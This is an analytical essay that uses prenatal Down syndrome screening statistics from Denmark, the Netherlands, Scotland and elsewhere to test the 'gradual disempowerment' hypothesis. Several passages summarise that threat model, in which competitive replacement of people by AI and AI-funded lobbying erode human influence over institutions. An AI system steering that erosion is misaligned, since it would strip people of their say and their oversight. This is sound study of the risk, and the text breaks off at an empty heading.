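# Can uncoordinated choices eliminate a group? Prenatal screening as a model for gradual human disempowerment

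## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

Prenatal screening is testing during pregnancy to estimate the chance that a fetus has a particular condition. Down syndrome, a genetic condition that causes some degree of intellectual disability, is one of the main conditions health services screen for. Many couples end the pregnancy when they learn that the fetus has it, and in some countries births of children with Down syndrome have fallen far below the number that would occur without screening. This reduction is the combined result of couples' separate decisions about their own pregnancies, not of an order from any authority.

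Some AI researchers argue that humans could lose their influence over the world in a similar way, through many separate and sensible-looking choices to rely on machines, without anyone deciding to hand over control. It is easy to make this comparison too quickly, because the two cases differ. Screening is a case of uncoordinated selection, in which many people separately choose against a trait or group and its numbers fall, although nobody set out to reduce the total. In the AI case, people need not be choosing against humans as such, and human influence could fall even if the number of humans did not.

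### How a total can come about that nobody chose

Philosophers call an account of such a total an invisible-hand explanation, after Adam Smith's description of markets. In *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, Nozick (1994) says that such an explanation shows how a pattern that looks as if somebody must have designed it comes from people who had no such pattern in mind. The opposite, a hidden-hand explanation, traces apparently unrelated events to a plan. Nozick identifies two mechanisms behind invisible-hand patterns. A filter removes whatever does not fit the pattern. In an equilibrium process, each person adjusts to local conditions and so changes them for people nearby. He adds that the notion is "descriptive, not normative", so explaining a total this way does not show that the total is good.

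Definitions of an invisible-hand explanation differ on how much the participants may foresee or intend. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit held in 1978 that they must neither foresee the overall result nor intend it. Curren (1987), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*, thought this too strict, because people in a competitive market might foresee the price of beets, or even try to push it to that level, and still have no power over it. Curren would require only that no single person or body has the power to produce the result while also foreseeing it and trying to bring it about. *Invisible-hand explanations* (2013) loosens the definition further and lets people act with a view to the outcome, provided they see it as a sum of individual acts and not as something they do together.

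The difference in wording matters for screening. England publishes its figures on Down syndrome births and terminations, so anybody can foresee the total, which might be enough to disqualify the case under the 1978 wording. Under Curren's wording, the couples clearly qualify, because none of them has any power over the national number. A health ministry is harder to classify. It pays for the tests and can read the statistics, so only the effort is in doubt.

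The economist Thomas Schelling showed how poorly a total can reflect the people who produce it. His *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) describes a row of 70 people, half of one kind and half of the other, in random order. Each person looks at the four nearest neighbors on each side and is content if at least four of those eight are of his own kind. Starting from the left, each discontented person moves in turn to the nearest spot that meets this condition. At first, 26 people are discontented. The first passes six neighbors to reach a spot where two of the four people on each side are like him. Each move changes both the neighborhood a person leaves and the one he enters, and by the end of the round eight people are newly discontented. After they move too, everyone is satisfied.

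By that time the row consists of six solid blocks, averaging about twelve people each, and 81.5 percent of all neighbors are of the same kind. The average person, counting himself, now has more than five of his own kind nearby for every one of the other, though he required only five to four. Thirty of the 70 have no neighbor of the other kind. Alternating the two kinds along the row would also have satisfied everybody, so the preferences did not require the blocks. Schelling (1969), in *Models of Segregation*, notes in a related model that the results stay the same even if most people prefer a mixture and leave only when the imbalance gets too large.

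A lopsided total is therefore weak evidence about motives. A steep fall in births of children with Down syndrome does not by itself show what couples think of people with Down syndrome. Schelling mentions marriage as a reproductive example. It is a private matter with genetic consequences for the whole population, but few couples outside royal families marry as part of a genetic plan.

Schelling's model shows that uncoordinated choices can produce segregation, but not that they caused it in any real case. He left out organized discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and he acknowledged that his mechanism might be only the third most important cause of segregation. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an admiring note on it, goes further and says the model has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of racial segregation as Americans practiced it. Anyone who claims that a real aggregate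 outcome was unplanned therefore has to look for evidence that someone planned it.

Schelling's residents got the neighbors they asked for, but the economist Alfred Kahn studied how people can lose something they would have paid to keep. His example, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells, is the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only transport that ran reliably in all weather. Travelers took the car, the bus or the plane when they could, so the line lost money and closed in May 1959. The closure dismayed the same travelers whose choices had caused it. Kahn called this the tyranny of small decisions. If a hundred customers each choose x, and the market responds with the large outcome X, those customers would not necessarily have voted for X.

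Kahn also proposed a test, which asks how much each resident would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. If the pledges exceed what people actually spent on fares, the closure was a market failure. Kahn thought the closure of Ithaca's railway was a market failure by this test, though his evidence was introspection. The ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to nature in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982). He reports that almost half the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970, one small tract at a time, and that nobody ever asked a higher authority to decide about the marshland as a whole. He says the public would probably have voted for preservation, but his evidence has a similar weakness to Kahn's because he cites no poll.

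"Nobody chose it" and "people would have rejected it" are separate claims, and only the second makes the outcome a tyranny. For screening, the first is fairly easy to defend. The second would need evidence about what parents or voters would say if asked about the combined effect of individual choices.

### Down syndrome, and the steps from screening to a decision

Down syndrome results from an extra copy, complete or partial, of chromosome 21. *Neuronal oscillations in cognition* attributes about 95 percent of cases to trisomy 21, which means having three copies of the chromosome instead of two, and puts the worldwide rate at about one in 800 births. Usually, the chromosomes failed to separate properly when the egg formed. This happens more often as women get older. *The Multifactorial Causes of Down Syndrome During Pregnancy* gives the chance of having a child with Down syndrome as 1 in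 1,980 at age 20 and 1 in 267 at age 36. Most babies with the condition still have younger mothers, because younger women have most of the babies, according to *Discovering down's syndrome*.

Everyone with Down syndrome has some intellectual disability and low muscle tone, but the severity varies widely. About half have a congenital heart defect, and hearing problems are common. Prenatal tests check for the extra chromosome but do not show how severe the disability will be. *Structural Magnetic Resonance Imaging-Based Surface Morphometry Analysis of Pediatric Down Syndrome* cites reviews that put life expectancy for people with Down syndrome at 9 years in 1929 and roughly 60 in 2010.

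A screening test estimates how likely a fetus is to have a condition, while a diagnostic test establishes whether it does. *Down syndrome screening and diagnosis practices in Europe, United States, Australia* (Wilmot, de Graaf and colleagues, 2023) describes how countries typically began with an ultrasound measurement of the fetus, added blood tests, and in the last decade or so adopted non-invasive prenatal testing (NIPT), which analyzes fetal DNA in the pregnant woman's blood. NIPT is a screening test, so a positive result needs to be confirmed by chorionic villus sampling, usually in the first trimester, or amniocentesis, usually in the second. Both are more than 99 percent accurate but carry a small risk of miscarriage. Health services used to offer these invasive tests mainly to older women, but now they mostly screen first and offer invasive testing to women whose results show a higher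 chance of the condition.

In Great Britain, a midwife or doctor first offers a blood test combined with ultrasound (Rutter, Hastings and colleagues, *Down Syndrome in British Maternity Care*, 2025). At least 88 percent of eligible women in England accepted initial screening in 2023–24. A woman with a higher-chance result can then have NIPT, go straight to a diagnostic test, or stop there. If the diagnosis is Down syndrome, she decides whether to continue the pregnancy. The process therefore involves at least three decisions, and a woman can stop at each one. Selective termination means ending a pregnancy because of a condition found in the fetus. British law permits it for Down syndrome at any stage, and the National Health Service pays for the tests and the termination.

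The statistics are easy to misread because people leave the path at different points. In England in 2021, 87.3 percent of pregnancies with a confirmed prenatal diagnosis of Down syndrome ended in termination, 973 in all. The share of expected births that termination prevented was lower, because 700 babies with Down syndrome were born that year, many to women who had declined testing or whose screening result had been reassuring. The 973 terminations are 58 percent of terminations and births combined, and even that overstates the share prevented, since some of the terminated pregnancies would have miscarried.

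Two measures avoid the confusion. Live birth prevalence is the number of babies born alive with a condition per 10,000 live births. The reduction percentage is the share of expected live births with the condition that do not occur because of selective termination. *Renal Involvement in Down Syndrome* gives a European live birth prevalence of about 10.1, against an estimated 21.7 without terminations, a reduction of about 53 percent. The expected number also changes, mainly because women are having children later, so the number of live births can stay flat even when many pregnancies are selectively terminated. Wilmot and colleagues report that in Europe the births expected without selective termination rose by 44 percent between 1991 and 2015, while selective terminations rose by about 347 percent.

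### The AI hypothesis, and three different losses

The hypothesis about AI is called gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental improvements in AI, without any coordinated grab for power. They say these institutions have served people because they needed human participation to thrive. Once machines are the more competitive choice for labor, decisions, art and even companionship, organizations that keep humans in those roles lose out to organizations that don't, and institutions have less reason to look after people. This competition is a filter in Nozick's sense. Screening has nothing quite like it, because couples who accept a test do not drive out couples who decline. In October 2026, CBS News covered the idea for a general audience in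 *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

A group can lose members, support or standing. Support means the services, research and public sympathy that its members receive. Standing means the group's recognized claim to rights, legal protection and a say in decisions. Each of these losses can happen without the others.

*Down Syndrome—Basque Alzheimer Initiative (DS-BAI)* reports that births of children with Down syndrome have fallen significantly in developed countries, while access to jobs, help with independent living and suitable housing has improved. The number of adults with Down syndrome has grown because people live much longer. The fall in births has therefore not yet made the group smaller, and may not for decades. This evidence doesn't show what will happen to support once the adult population shrinks too.

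A group can lose support while keeping its numbers and standing. Ithaca lost its train, but its people were no fewer afterwards and kept their votes. A group can also lose only its standing. For example, a government could take the vote from a minority without changing the group's size or pensions. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a milder version of this, in which a state lives mainly on taxes from AI profits and has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. Such a state might still pay those citizens generously.

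The screening figures measure a group's size, while gradual disempowerment is mainly a claim about a group's standing. Even a steep drop in live birth prevalence is not evidence for the AI hypothesis unless someone can show that a loss of numbers tends to bring a loss of standing, or that the same mechanism produces both.

### Five questions for every case

1. Who chooses?
2. Who loses?
3. Who set the menu of options?
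4. Does each choice make the next one more likely?
5. Can the trend reverse?

In Ithaca, the travelers who made the choices also bore the loss, so Kahn could sensibly ask what they would have paid. With screening, prospective parents make the choices, but if a smaller community is a loss, it falls largely on people with Down syndrome and their families. The comparison with AI does not require settling the separate dispute over whether a termination wrongs the fetus. The AI hypothesis looks more like Ithaca in this respect, because the workers, customers and managers who turn to AI would be among the people who lose influence.

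A phrase like "nobody decided" tends to hide the question of who set the menu of choices. Nozick considers institutions whose designers arrange the incentives so that people will produce a certain pattern, and he remarks that the pattern is then invisible to the people inside but not to the designers. Officials have shaped the choices in screening. Across Europe, the United States, Australia and New Zealand, Wilmot and colleagues found that the share of countries whose governments fully fund abortion after a diagnosis of Down syndrome rose from 52.4 percent in 1990 to 73.8 percent in 2021. Countries also present screening differently. Dutch counselors tell couples about a legal "right not to know", while Danish services frame the offer positively, and uptake in Denmark is very high.

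Pressure can also come from the person making the offer. Rutter and colleagues surveyed 280 British mothers of children with Down syndrome. Of the 163 who had been offered a diagnostic test, nearly all understood that it was optional, yet a third felt pressured to have it. Of the 52 who answered questions about their care after a prenatal diagnosis, ten felt pressured to terminate and none felt pressured to continue. All the mothers had continued their pregnancies, and charities recruited them, so the survey cannot show how common such pressure is among everyone offered testing, but it does show that some women felt the choice came with a recommendation.

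Reinforcement is built into Schelling's row, where each move can make someone else want to move. It is much less obvious in screening. One couple's decision doesn't change the next couple's chance of a diagnosis, so any influence would have to come through expectations. Wilmot and colleagues warn of "routinization", in which counselors, family and friends come to assume that a couple will test and then terminate, but they do not measure it. Kulveit and colleagues make reinforcement central to their case, arguing that companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to shape policy and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.

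The cases differ most in how they can be reversed. In Schelling's model, complete segregation is stable because nobody will move first, although a group moving together could break it. Down syndrome is unusual because selection does not remove its cause. Most cases come from a new error in the formation of an egg, so the condition recurs in every generation, whatever the previous one chose. If couples began to decide differently, births of children with Down syndrome would recover within a year or so, but the number of adults with the condition would take decades to recover.

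## Denmark: births of children with Down syndrome after screening was offered to all

Denmark was the first country to offer free screening for Down syndrome to every pregnant woman, according to *National screening guidelines and developments in prenatal diagnoses and live births* (Lou, Petersen and colleagues, 2018). More than 90 percent of women accept. Danish laboratories also report nearly every chromosome test to a national register, so researchers can follow diagnoses and births from year to year. In 2005, just after the offer to all women began, births of children with Down syndrome fell by almost half. The state had changed what it offered, while couples who received a diagnosis were deciding much as they had before.

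### From an age limit to an offer for everyone

Danish doctors did eight amniocenteses in 1970 and 614 in 1975, the year the interior ministry set up a committee to plan an expansion. *Det fosterdiagnostiske program i Danmark*, a history by the Danish Council on Ethics, quotes the committee's 1977 report. The committee argued that prenatal diagnosis could prevent the birth of children with lifelong disabilities who would need repeated hospital stays or institutional care. It thought this would spare families great suffering, and that it would save public money if doctors tested the right women.

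Denmark set the age threshold for testing at 35 because the committee calculated that the tests would save more than they cost only for women that age and over. It estimated that testing 3,521 of these women would prevent the births of 21 children with Down syndrome a year. The tests would cost 9.5 million kroner, while the public cost of those children would be just over 13 million. For women aged 30 to 34, the tests would cost 27.3 million and save 12.1 million, and for women under 30 they would cost 152 million and save 28.1 million.

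That cutoff excluded most cases. The committee expected 83 fetuses with Down syndrome a year among women of all ages, so its plan would have prevented about a quarter of the births. Parliament's finance committee approved permanent funding in 1980, and family doctors began referring women under national rules in 1981. In 1988 doctors did 7,411 invasive tests, and 133 women had a termination after one, counting all conditions.

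In 1994, Denmark introduced the triple test, a blood test that gave women an estimate of risk before they decided on an invasive procedure. Lou and colleagues report that the number of invasive procedures then fell for the first time in 20 years. The service's official aim also changed that year. After consulting a range of organizations, the Danish Health Authority concluded that the 1981 aim no longer matched medical practice or attitudes elsewhere in society. The new aim was to give women at increased risk a sound basis for their own decisions, though the authority added that absolutely neutral counseling was hardly possible.

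In 2003 a working group recommended replacing the age limit with combined screening, which estimates risk from a blood test for two substances and an ultrasound measurement of the fluid at the back of the fetus's neck. The group expected this to at least halve the number of invasive tests while finding twice as many fetuses with Down syndrome. Parliament debated the purpose of prenatal diagnosis that May. The new guidelines came out in 2004, and all maternity wards adopted combined screening over the next two years.

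The authority wrote that the purpose of prenatal diagnosis "is not to prevent the birth of children with serious illness or disability" but to help a pregnant woman make her own choices, if she wants such help. It said counselors should respect both her right to know and her right not to know. DSAM (2005), a guide for family doctors, gave the same purpose and attributed it to Parliament.

### What happened to births

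Det Etiske Råd reprints the register's figures for the years on either side of the change.

| Year | Invasive tests | Prenatal diagnoses of Down syndrome | Terminations after diagnosis | Live births with Down syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 7,526 | 79 | 78 | 55 |
| 2001 | 7,218 | 72 | 71 | 60 |
| 2002 | 7,139 | 75 | 74 | 56 |
| 2003 | 6,463 | 73 | 73 | 65 |
| 2004 | 5,004 | 95 | 95 | 61 |
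| 2005 | 3,793 | 130 | 126 | 32 |
| 2006 | 3,640 | 119 | 117 | 33 |
| 2007 | 3,407 | 121 | 119 | 27 |

Births of children with Down syndrome averaged 59 a year from 2000 to 2004 and 31 a year from 2005 to 2007. The working group's forecast was roughly right. Invasive tests fell by more than half, and diagnoses rose by about two-thirds, somewhat short of the predicted doubling. Doctors found one case of Down syndrome for every 95 invasive tests in 2000 and one for every 28 in 2007.

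From 2000 through 2004, women ended 391 of the 394 pregnancies with a prenatal diagnosis of Down syndrome, or 99 percent. From 2005 through 2007, they ended 362 of 370, or 98 percent, and four of the eight women who continued had learned of the diagnosis at 28 weeks or later. So the fall in births cannot have come from couples growing less willing to continue a pregnancy after a diagnosis. The termination rate hardly changed, though one might have expected it to drop noticeably because the new offer reached many younger women whom the old rules had not covered.

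Births have stayed low since. DKNyt's *Kun 20 nyfødte med Downs syndrom i 2011* gives the counts for 2006 to 2011 as 33, 28, 29, 27, 25 and 20, and Lou and colleagues found that births settled at 23 to 35 a year up to 2016. CPH Post's *Record low numbers of children with Down Syndrome being born* reported 18 births in 2019, the lowest count since the register began in 1970. That is about 2.9 per 10,000 live births. The newspaper also gave an average of about 33 births a year since 2005, which looks too high. The counts from 2005 to 2011 average about 28, so births would have had to average about 38 a year over the next seven years for the overall average to reach 33.

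The first count for a year also tends to be too low, because doctors do not diagnose every child right away. The figure for 2010 rose from 21 to 25 when the register added children diagnosed in 2011. The 20 births first reported for 2011 are below the range that Lou and colleagues later published, so that figure presumably rose too. The 18 for 2019 may also have risen.

The 2019 figure is poor evidence that births had begun a new decline, because even a complete count of a rare event varies by chance. If many pregnancies each have a small, independent chance of ending in the birth of a child with Down syndrome, the yearly total typically differs from its long-run average by about the square root of that average. For an average of 28, that is a little over five, so most years should fall between 23 and 33. A total of 18 or fewer would occur by chance in about three years out of 100, and the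 chance of at least one such year between 2005 and 2019 is more than one in three. Catholic News Agency (2020) quotes much the same judgment, that the record was "probably an expression of a random fluctuation".

The number of women who continue after a diagnosis is smaller still. CPH Post's *More Danes choosing to keep Down’s Syndrome babies* (2018) reported 13 such births in 2017, compared with two in 2014 and 2015. In 2019 there were seven. The rise from two to 13 is hard to attribute to chance alone, but its cause is unclear. Olav Bjørn Petersen, a doctor interviewed by the newspaper, mentioned closer cooperation with the national Down syndrome association, but said it was difficult to be precise without having spoken to the families.

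### The new abortion limit

Until 2025 a Danish woman could end a pregnancy without permission only in the first 12 weeks. Combined screening is done between weeks 11 and 14, and diagnostic testing follows it, so a diagnosis of Down syndrome often came after the 12-week limit. The woman then had to apply to a regional council of two doctors and an official with legal or social training, all of whom had to agree. Det Etiske Råd reports that in 2008 the councils received 460 applications to end a pregnancy because the child might have a serious disorder, and they approved 451. Three of the nine refusals were overturned on appeal.

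Parliament has since raised the abortion limit to 18 weeks, effective June 2025. The vote was 74 to 29, according to Resonans' *Denmark raises abortion limit* (2025). One reason for the change was to give women more time to think and act after first-trimester scans. Bloomberg's *Denmark eases abortion law to let women to terminate pregnancies later* traces this reason to a recommendation by the ethics council.

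The first full calendar year of births under the new limit is 2026, so it is too early to measure any effect. A large effect seems unlikely, because nearly all women with a diagnosis already chose termination and the councils already approved nearly all their requests. The law does change the state's role in the decision, because a couple who learn of the diagnosis before week 18 no longer need a public body's approval.

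### Why births do not fall to zero

Screening on this scale still leaves a substantial number of births, and a short formula shows why:

share still born = 1 − (uptake × detection × termination after detection)

Uptake is the share of women who accept screening, and detection is the share of their affected pregnancies that testing finds. The product in brackets is the percentage reduction. Suppose, for illustration, that uptake is 90 percent, detection is 90 percent and termination after detection is 95 percent. These are round numbers, not Danish measurements.

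For every 100 children with Down syndrome who would be born without screening, about 23 are still born when it is offered to all. The mothers of 10 decline screening, and testing misses 9 of the other 90. Of the 81 detected pregnancies, about 77 end in termination and 4 continue. If every woman with a detected pregnancy chose termination, the other 19 would still be born.

On these numbers, most parents of children with Down syndrome do not know about the condition until after the birth, which fits what happened in Denmark. Lou and colleagues found that most of the children born with Down syndrome there after 2004 did not get a diagnosis until after birth. In 2019, the parents of seven of the 18 children born with it had a prenatal diagnosis.

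From 2005 through 2007, Denmark had 92 births of children with Down syndrome and 362 terminations, so births made up 20 percent of the two combined. If one in five of the terminated pregnancies would have miscarried anyway, births made up 24 percent of the pregnancies that would have reached birth without termination.

The formula assumes that women who decline screening are as likely to carry a fetus with Down syndrome as women who accept. It also treats detection as a single step, although a woman with a high-risk result can still refuse the diagnostic test. Det Etiske Råd says about 15 percent of high-risk women refuse invasive tests, some of them because their estimated risk is only just above the threshold of 1 in 300. If 15 percent of the affected pregnancies with a high-risk result went undiagnosed for this reason, about 35 births in 100 would remain instead of 23. The true loss is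 probably smaller, since women near the threshold are the least likely of the high-risk group to be carrying an affected fetus. High-risk women can also choose NIPT over an invasive test. National guidelines have included it since 2017, but only for women at increased risk, as *Trends in Non-invasive Prenatal Screening and Invasive Testing* explains, and few Danish women use it compared with women elsewhere, according to Gadsbøll, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Increased nuchal translucency thickness and normal chromosomal microarray*.

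Because the formula multiplies its three terms, a low value for any one of them keeps the number of births high. If half of women accepted screening and nothing else changed, 57 births in 100 would remain. A country could therefore have far more births than Denmark even if its couples made the same decisions after a diagnosis.

### Has Down syndrome disappeared from Iceland?

Two or three children with Down syndrome are born in Iceland each year, according to *Declining birth rates of children with Downs Syndrome in the Nordic countries*, an article from the United Nations information center UNRIC, despite a popular claim that such births have disappeared there. About 80 to 85 percent of pregnant women in Iceland have screening, and nearly all who receive a confirmed diagnosis end the pregnancy. The uptake figure alone makes disappearance implausible. If 15 to 20 percent of women are never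 screened, then of every 100 births of children with Down syndrome expected without screening, roughly 15 to 20 will still happen even if the tests miss nothing. If the tests detect 90 percent of cases, 24 to 28 will.

The claim is easy to believe because the numbers are so small. With a true average of 2.5 births a year, chance alone would produce a year with none about once in 12 years, and a year with five or more about once in nine. A reporter could therefore write about a disappearance after a year with no births, or a resurgence after a year with five, even though couples were choosing exactly as before.

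Ástríður Stefánsdóttir, a professor of applied ethics at the University of Iceland, accepts that the incidence is low but says it takes about ten years to see a real shift. The square-root rule supports her claim, since the typical chance deviation is more than 60 percent of the average in a single year but 20 percent over ten years.

### Who chose the Danish total?

Danish couples' choices fit the definition of uncoordinated selection well, since nothing suggests that the couples had the national number of births with Down syndrome in mind. It is harder to say whether the state aimed to change that number, and the answer depends on the period.

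Between 1977 and 1994, Denmark's prenatal testing program was meant to reduce births of children with lifelong disabilities. The 1977 committee wanted this result and had a target group, a forecast and a budget. The program was therefore coordinated, although women could refuse the test. It was also meant to save money on support by reducing the number of people who would need it. The calculated savings were the costs of treating and caring for children who would not be born.

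Denmark's age-based screening program was meant to prevent 21 births of children with Down syndrome a year. By 2004 the state had given up that aim. After the authorities adopted a program that was explicitly not for preventing births, the yearly number of children born with Down syndrome fell steeply, by 28.

There are reasons to take the new aim seriously. A patients' rights law had come into force in 1998, and the Health Authority argued that Denmark would not have a public screening program, because offering information was different from recommending a test. The 2003 working group wanted family doctors to find out first whether a woman wished to hear about prenatal diagnosis, and to say no more if she did not.

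But the same working group had forecast that doctors would find twice as many affected fetuses, and the register showed that nearly every such finding led to a termination. Officials almost certainly saw that births would drop. In 2009 several members of the ethics council (Det Etiske Råd), seven of them named, judged that Parliament's intentions had not been fulfilled and that the offer had become general screening. In the council's *Fremtidens fosterdiagnostik* (2009), ten members wanted Parliament to regulate prenatal diagnosis more actively, while seven thought Parliament already had enough influence through the laws governing it.

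Officials in 2004 designed and paid for a program whose effect on births was predictable, though this doesn't prove that they wanted fewer children with Down syndrome. Curren's definition of an invisible-hand explanation rules out an outcome only when one body combines power, foresight and effort. The Danish state foresaw the fall in births, or could have. Its power was partial, since offering a test prevents no births unless couples act on the result. But couples responded so consistently that changing the offer was enough to change the total. Lou and colleagues similarly conclude that, although the technology kept improving, the marked shifts came when Denmark introduced national guidelines and hospitals followed them. Accounts that use Denmark as an example of a total nobody chose should therefore mention that the authorities decided what screening to offer.

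Stefánsdóttir sensibly distinguishes a couple's choice, which she says is private and deserves support, from the decision about which tests maternity care should offer, which she considers professional and political. She says people with disabilities and their families should have a central part in that decision.

The Danish authorities have also treated wording as part of the offer. When Sundhedsstyrelsen, the Health Authority, revised the guidelines in 2017, it kept the basic structure but wrote that ending and continuing a pregnancy after a serious finding should be equal alternatives. It replaced "chromosome error" with "chromosome deviation", renamed the "malformation scan" the "second-trimester scan", and changed "risk" to "probability" in the leaflet for parents. *Fosterdiagnostik*, a page on the public health portal sundhed.dk, now lists the program's purposes starting with preparing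 parents and staff for a child with special needs and ending with the possibility of applying for a termination.

It is uncertain whether such changes affect what couples decide. Grete Fält-Hansen, who heads the national Down syndrome association, told Danish television that many people "switch to autopilot" when they hear the diagnosis. Her organization would like more couples to continue their pregnancies. A termination rate of 98 percent is equally compatible with her description and with couples having thought the matter through before they took the test.

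Dorf, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied a different condition, Turner syndrome, in *A Qualitative Study of Parental Decision‐Making Following a Prenatal Diagnosis*. They interviewed 19 Danish parents from 12 families who had continued a pregnancy after the diagnosis. Girls with Turner syndrome lack all or part of one X chromosome. They are usually short and often infertile, but their intelligence is typically in the normal range. The parents kept returning to how serious the condition was. They decided gradually, weighing scan results, what doctors told them, the reactions of friends and family, and their growing attachment to the fetus. Some couples disagreed for a time. One mother described the decision as almost fifty-fifty and said that being given the choice at all weighed on her for the rest of the pregnancy.

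These parents chose deliberately, but they had all decided to continue the pregnancy, and the severity of Turner syndrome is more uncertain than that of Down syndrome. We can therefore learn little from their accounts about the couples behind the 98 percent. The same research group's earlier review of 27 studies is more suggestive about the state's role. It found that how counselors handled a Turner diagnosis was among the factors associated with whether parents ended the pregnancy, although this association does not show that the counseling changed anyone's mind.

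Couples must first decide whether to be screened at all, and there is better reason to think that the setting affects this decision. *Explaining variation in Down’s syndrome screening uptake* compared Denmark, where more than 90 percent of women accept screening, with England and the Netherlands, where fewer do. The three countries have much in common, including their health systems and abortion laws, and the researchers thought personal values alone were unlikely to explain the difference in uptake.

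## The Netherlands, Scotland and the United States: the same tests, different totals

The Netherlands adopted combined screening at nearly the same time as Denmark. Dutch doctors were allowed to raise the subject with any pregnant woman from 2004, and a national program began informing all pregnant women in 2007. Births of children with Down syndrome fell by almost half in Denmark after a similar change, but Dutch live birth prevalence averaged 13.6 per 10,000 from 2000 to 2013 and showed no trend.

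The Netherlands had no register of Down syndrome births, so de Groot-van der Mooren, Tamminga and colleagues (2018) estimated them in *Older mothers and increased impact of prenatal screening*. To find how many births to expect without selective terminations, they multiplied the number of women who gave birth at each age by the chance of Down syndrome at that age. They then subtracted about 0.7 of a birth for each termination, because roughly three in ten of those pregnancies would have miscarried. For 2013, they expected 384 births without terminations. Women had 221 terminations, which prevented about 157 births, so about 227 children with Down syndrome were born.

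### Two trends that cancel out

| Netherlands | 2000 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected births with Down syndrome per 10,000, without termination | 19.4 | 22.4 |
| Reduction percentage | 29.2 | 40.8 |
| Live birth prevalence | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Children born with Down syndrome | 284 | 227 |

Dutch mothers were getting older, which raised the expected rate, while screening found more cases. Doctors did fewer than half as many invasive tests in 2013 as in 2000 but made 265 diagnoses, up from 189. If mothers' ages had stayed as they were in 2000, the reduction percentage of 2013 would have lowered live birth prevalence to about 11.5. If screening had not changed while mothers got older, prevalence would have risen to about 15.9. The number of children born with the condition fell by a fifth, mostly because Dutch women had 17 percent fewer babies overall.

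The rate may have been less steady than this. De Groot-van der Mooren and colleagues cite another estimate, which rises from 11.6 per 10,000 in 1991 to 15.9 in 2002, then falls to 13.4 in 2013 and 11.1 in 2015. *Neonatal mortality and morbidity in Down syndrome* reports that Dutch hospitals began offering NIPT to women at increased risk in 2014 and to everyone in 2017. The fall to 11.1 came just after NIPT was introduced, but one or two years are too few to establish a change in trend. The steadier series ends before NIPT began.

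Norway has a national birth register, so the pattern there does not depend on a model of mothers' ages. *Impact of National Screening Programs on Down syndrome prevalence and outcomes* (2026) reports that prenatal detection of Down syndrome rose from 18 percent in 1999 to 70 percent in 2021. Live births stayed near 0.106 percent, or 10.6 per 10,000. Throughout, about 80 percent of women who received a prenatal diagnosis ended the pregnancy. Terminations rose from 20 to 55 percent of all recorded pregnancies with the condition. (The 1999 figures don't quite fit together, since terminations should not outnumber detected cases, but the direction is clear.)

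Recorded pregnancies with Down syndrome in Norway rose over the same years from 16.5 to 25.1 per 10,000. If 55 percent of those ended in termination, about 11.3 per 10,000 remained, or 10.5 after stillbirths, almost exactly the long-run rate of live births. Later motherhood probably explains only part of the rise. Women also ended these pregnancies about two weeks earlier in 2021 than in 1999, so the register now includes some that would once have miscarried before diagnosis.

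Scotland's live birth prevalence was also flat, at 9.5 per 10,000 from 2000 to 2021. Sebire, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Total and live birth prevalence of singleton pregnancies with Down's syndrome*, also broke the figures down by the mother's age and neighborhood. Compared with women under 25, women of 40 and over had 13.5 times the rate of recorded pregnancies with Down syndrome but about seven times the rate of live births with it. In the least deprived areas, where mothers tend to be older, the rate of affected pregnancies was 87 percent higher than in the most deprived areas, but the rate of live births was 9 percent higher, a difference that could be due to chance. A smaller share of affected pregnancies therefore ended in a live birth among older women and in the least deprived areas.

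The recorded Scottish rate is too low because the dataset misses cases. For April 2019 to December 2020, a fuller dataset that included genetic test results contained 127 pregnancies with Down syndrome, of which the main dataset had recorded only 84. Recording probably got worse from about 2017, so the true rate could have risen slightly while the recorded rate stayed flat. Scotland introduced NIPT only in September 2020, too late for this study to measure its effect.

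In the United States, later motherhood slightly outweighed the effect of screening. *People living with Down syndrome in the USA* (de Graaf, Buckley and Skotko, 2020) estimates that live birth prevalence rose from about 10.1 per 10,000 in the 1980s to 12.3 in the 2000s and 13.0 in 2014. The Adult Down Syndrome Center's *People Living with Down Syndrome* (2024) puts it at still about 13 in 2018. Wilmot and colleagues report that terminations also rose, by about 114 percent between 1990 and 2015, while the births expected without them rose by 38 percent.

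The same offsetting occurs in individual states. Massachusetts has older mothers than Kentucky, and its expected rate was 25.0 per 10,000 against Kentucky's 15.2. But terminations reduced births by 54 percent in Massachusetts and by 7 percent in Kentucky, so the actual rates were 11.5 and 14.0. Because these rates are fairly similar, someone who looked only at children born might assume that couples in the two states were making similar choices.

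### Europe, from Malta to Spain

Gert de Graaf of the Dutch Down Syndrome Foundation, Frank Buckley and the medical geneticist Brian Skotko have made the same kind of estimate for Europe. They spent three years gathering data from every country on the continent and used statistical models to fill the gaps, according to Massachusetts General Hospital, where Skotko works. They estimated that 8,031 children with Down syndrome were born each year from 2011 to 2015, 54% fewer than expected, Down Syndrome Education International (2020) reports. Those figures imply about 17,500 expected births a year.

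The average covers countries with very different reductions. Malta, which severely restricts abortion, had no reduction, while Spain's was 83 percent. The reduction was 71 percent in Southern Europe as a whole, 51 percent in Northern Europe and 38 percent in Eastern Europe.

The journal published a correction to the European paper in June 2022, but the main results changed little. In a digest of updated estimates by de Graaf, Buckley and Skotko from December 2022, the Russian charity Downside Up still gives about 8,000 births a year and a 54 percent reduction. The estimated number of people with Down syndrome living in Europe in 2015 rose only slightly, from 417,000 in the original paper to about 419,000 in the group's November 2022 fact sheet.

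Figures for single countries are less reliable than the European total. Downside Up compared the model's live birth prevalence with the figures of EUROCAT, a European network of registers of congenital conditions. For Britain the two nearly agree, at 10.3 and 10.2 per 10,000, but for Germany the model's figure is 12.2 and the registers' is 6.3. The error may well lie in the registers, since in many countries they cover only some regions, but a gap that large makes it unwise to rank countries with similar percentages. The difference between Malta and Spain is far too large for this problem to explain.

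### Who gets tested

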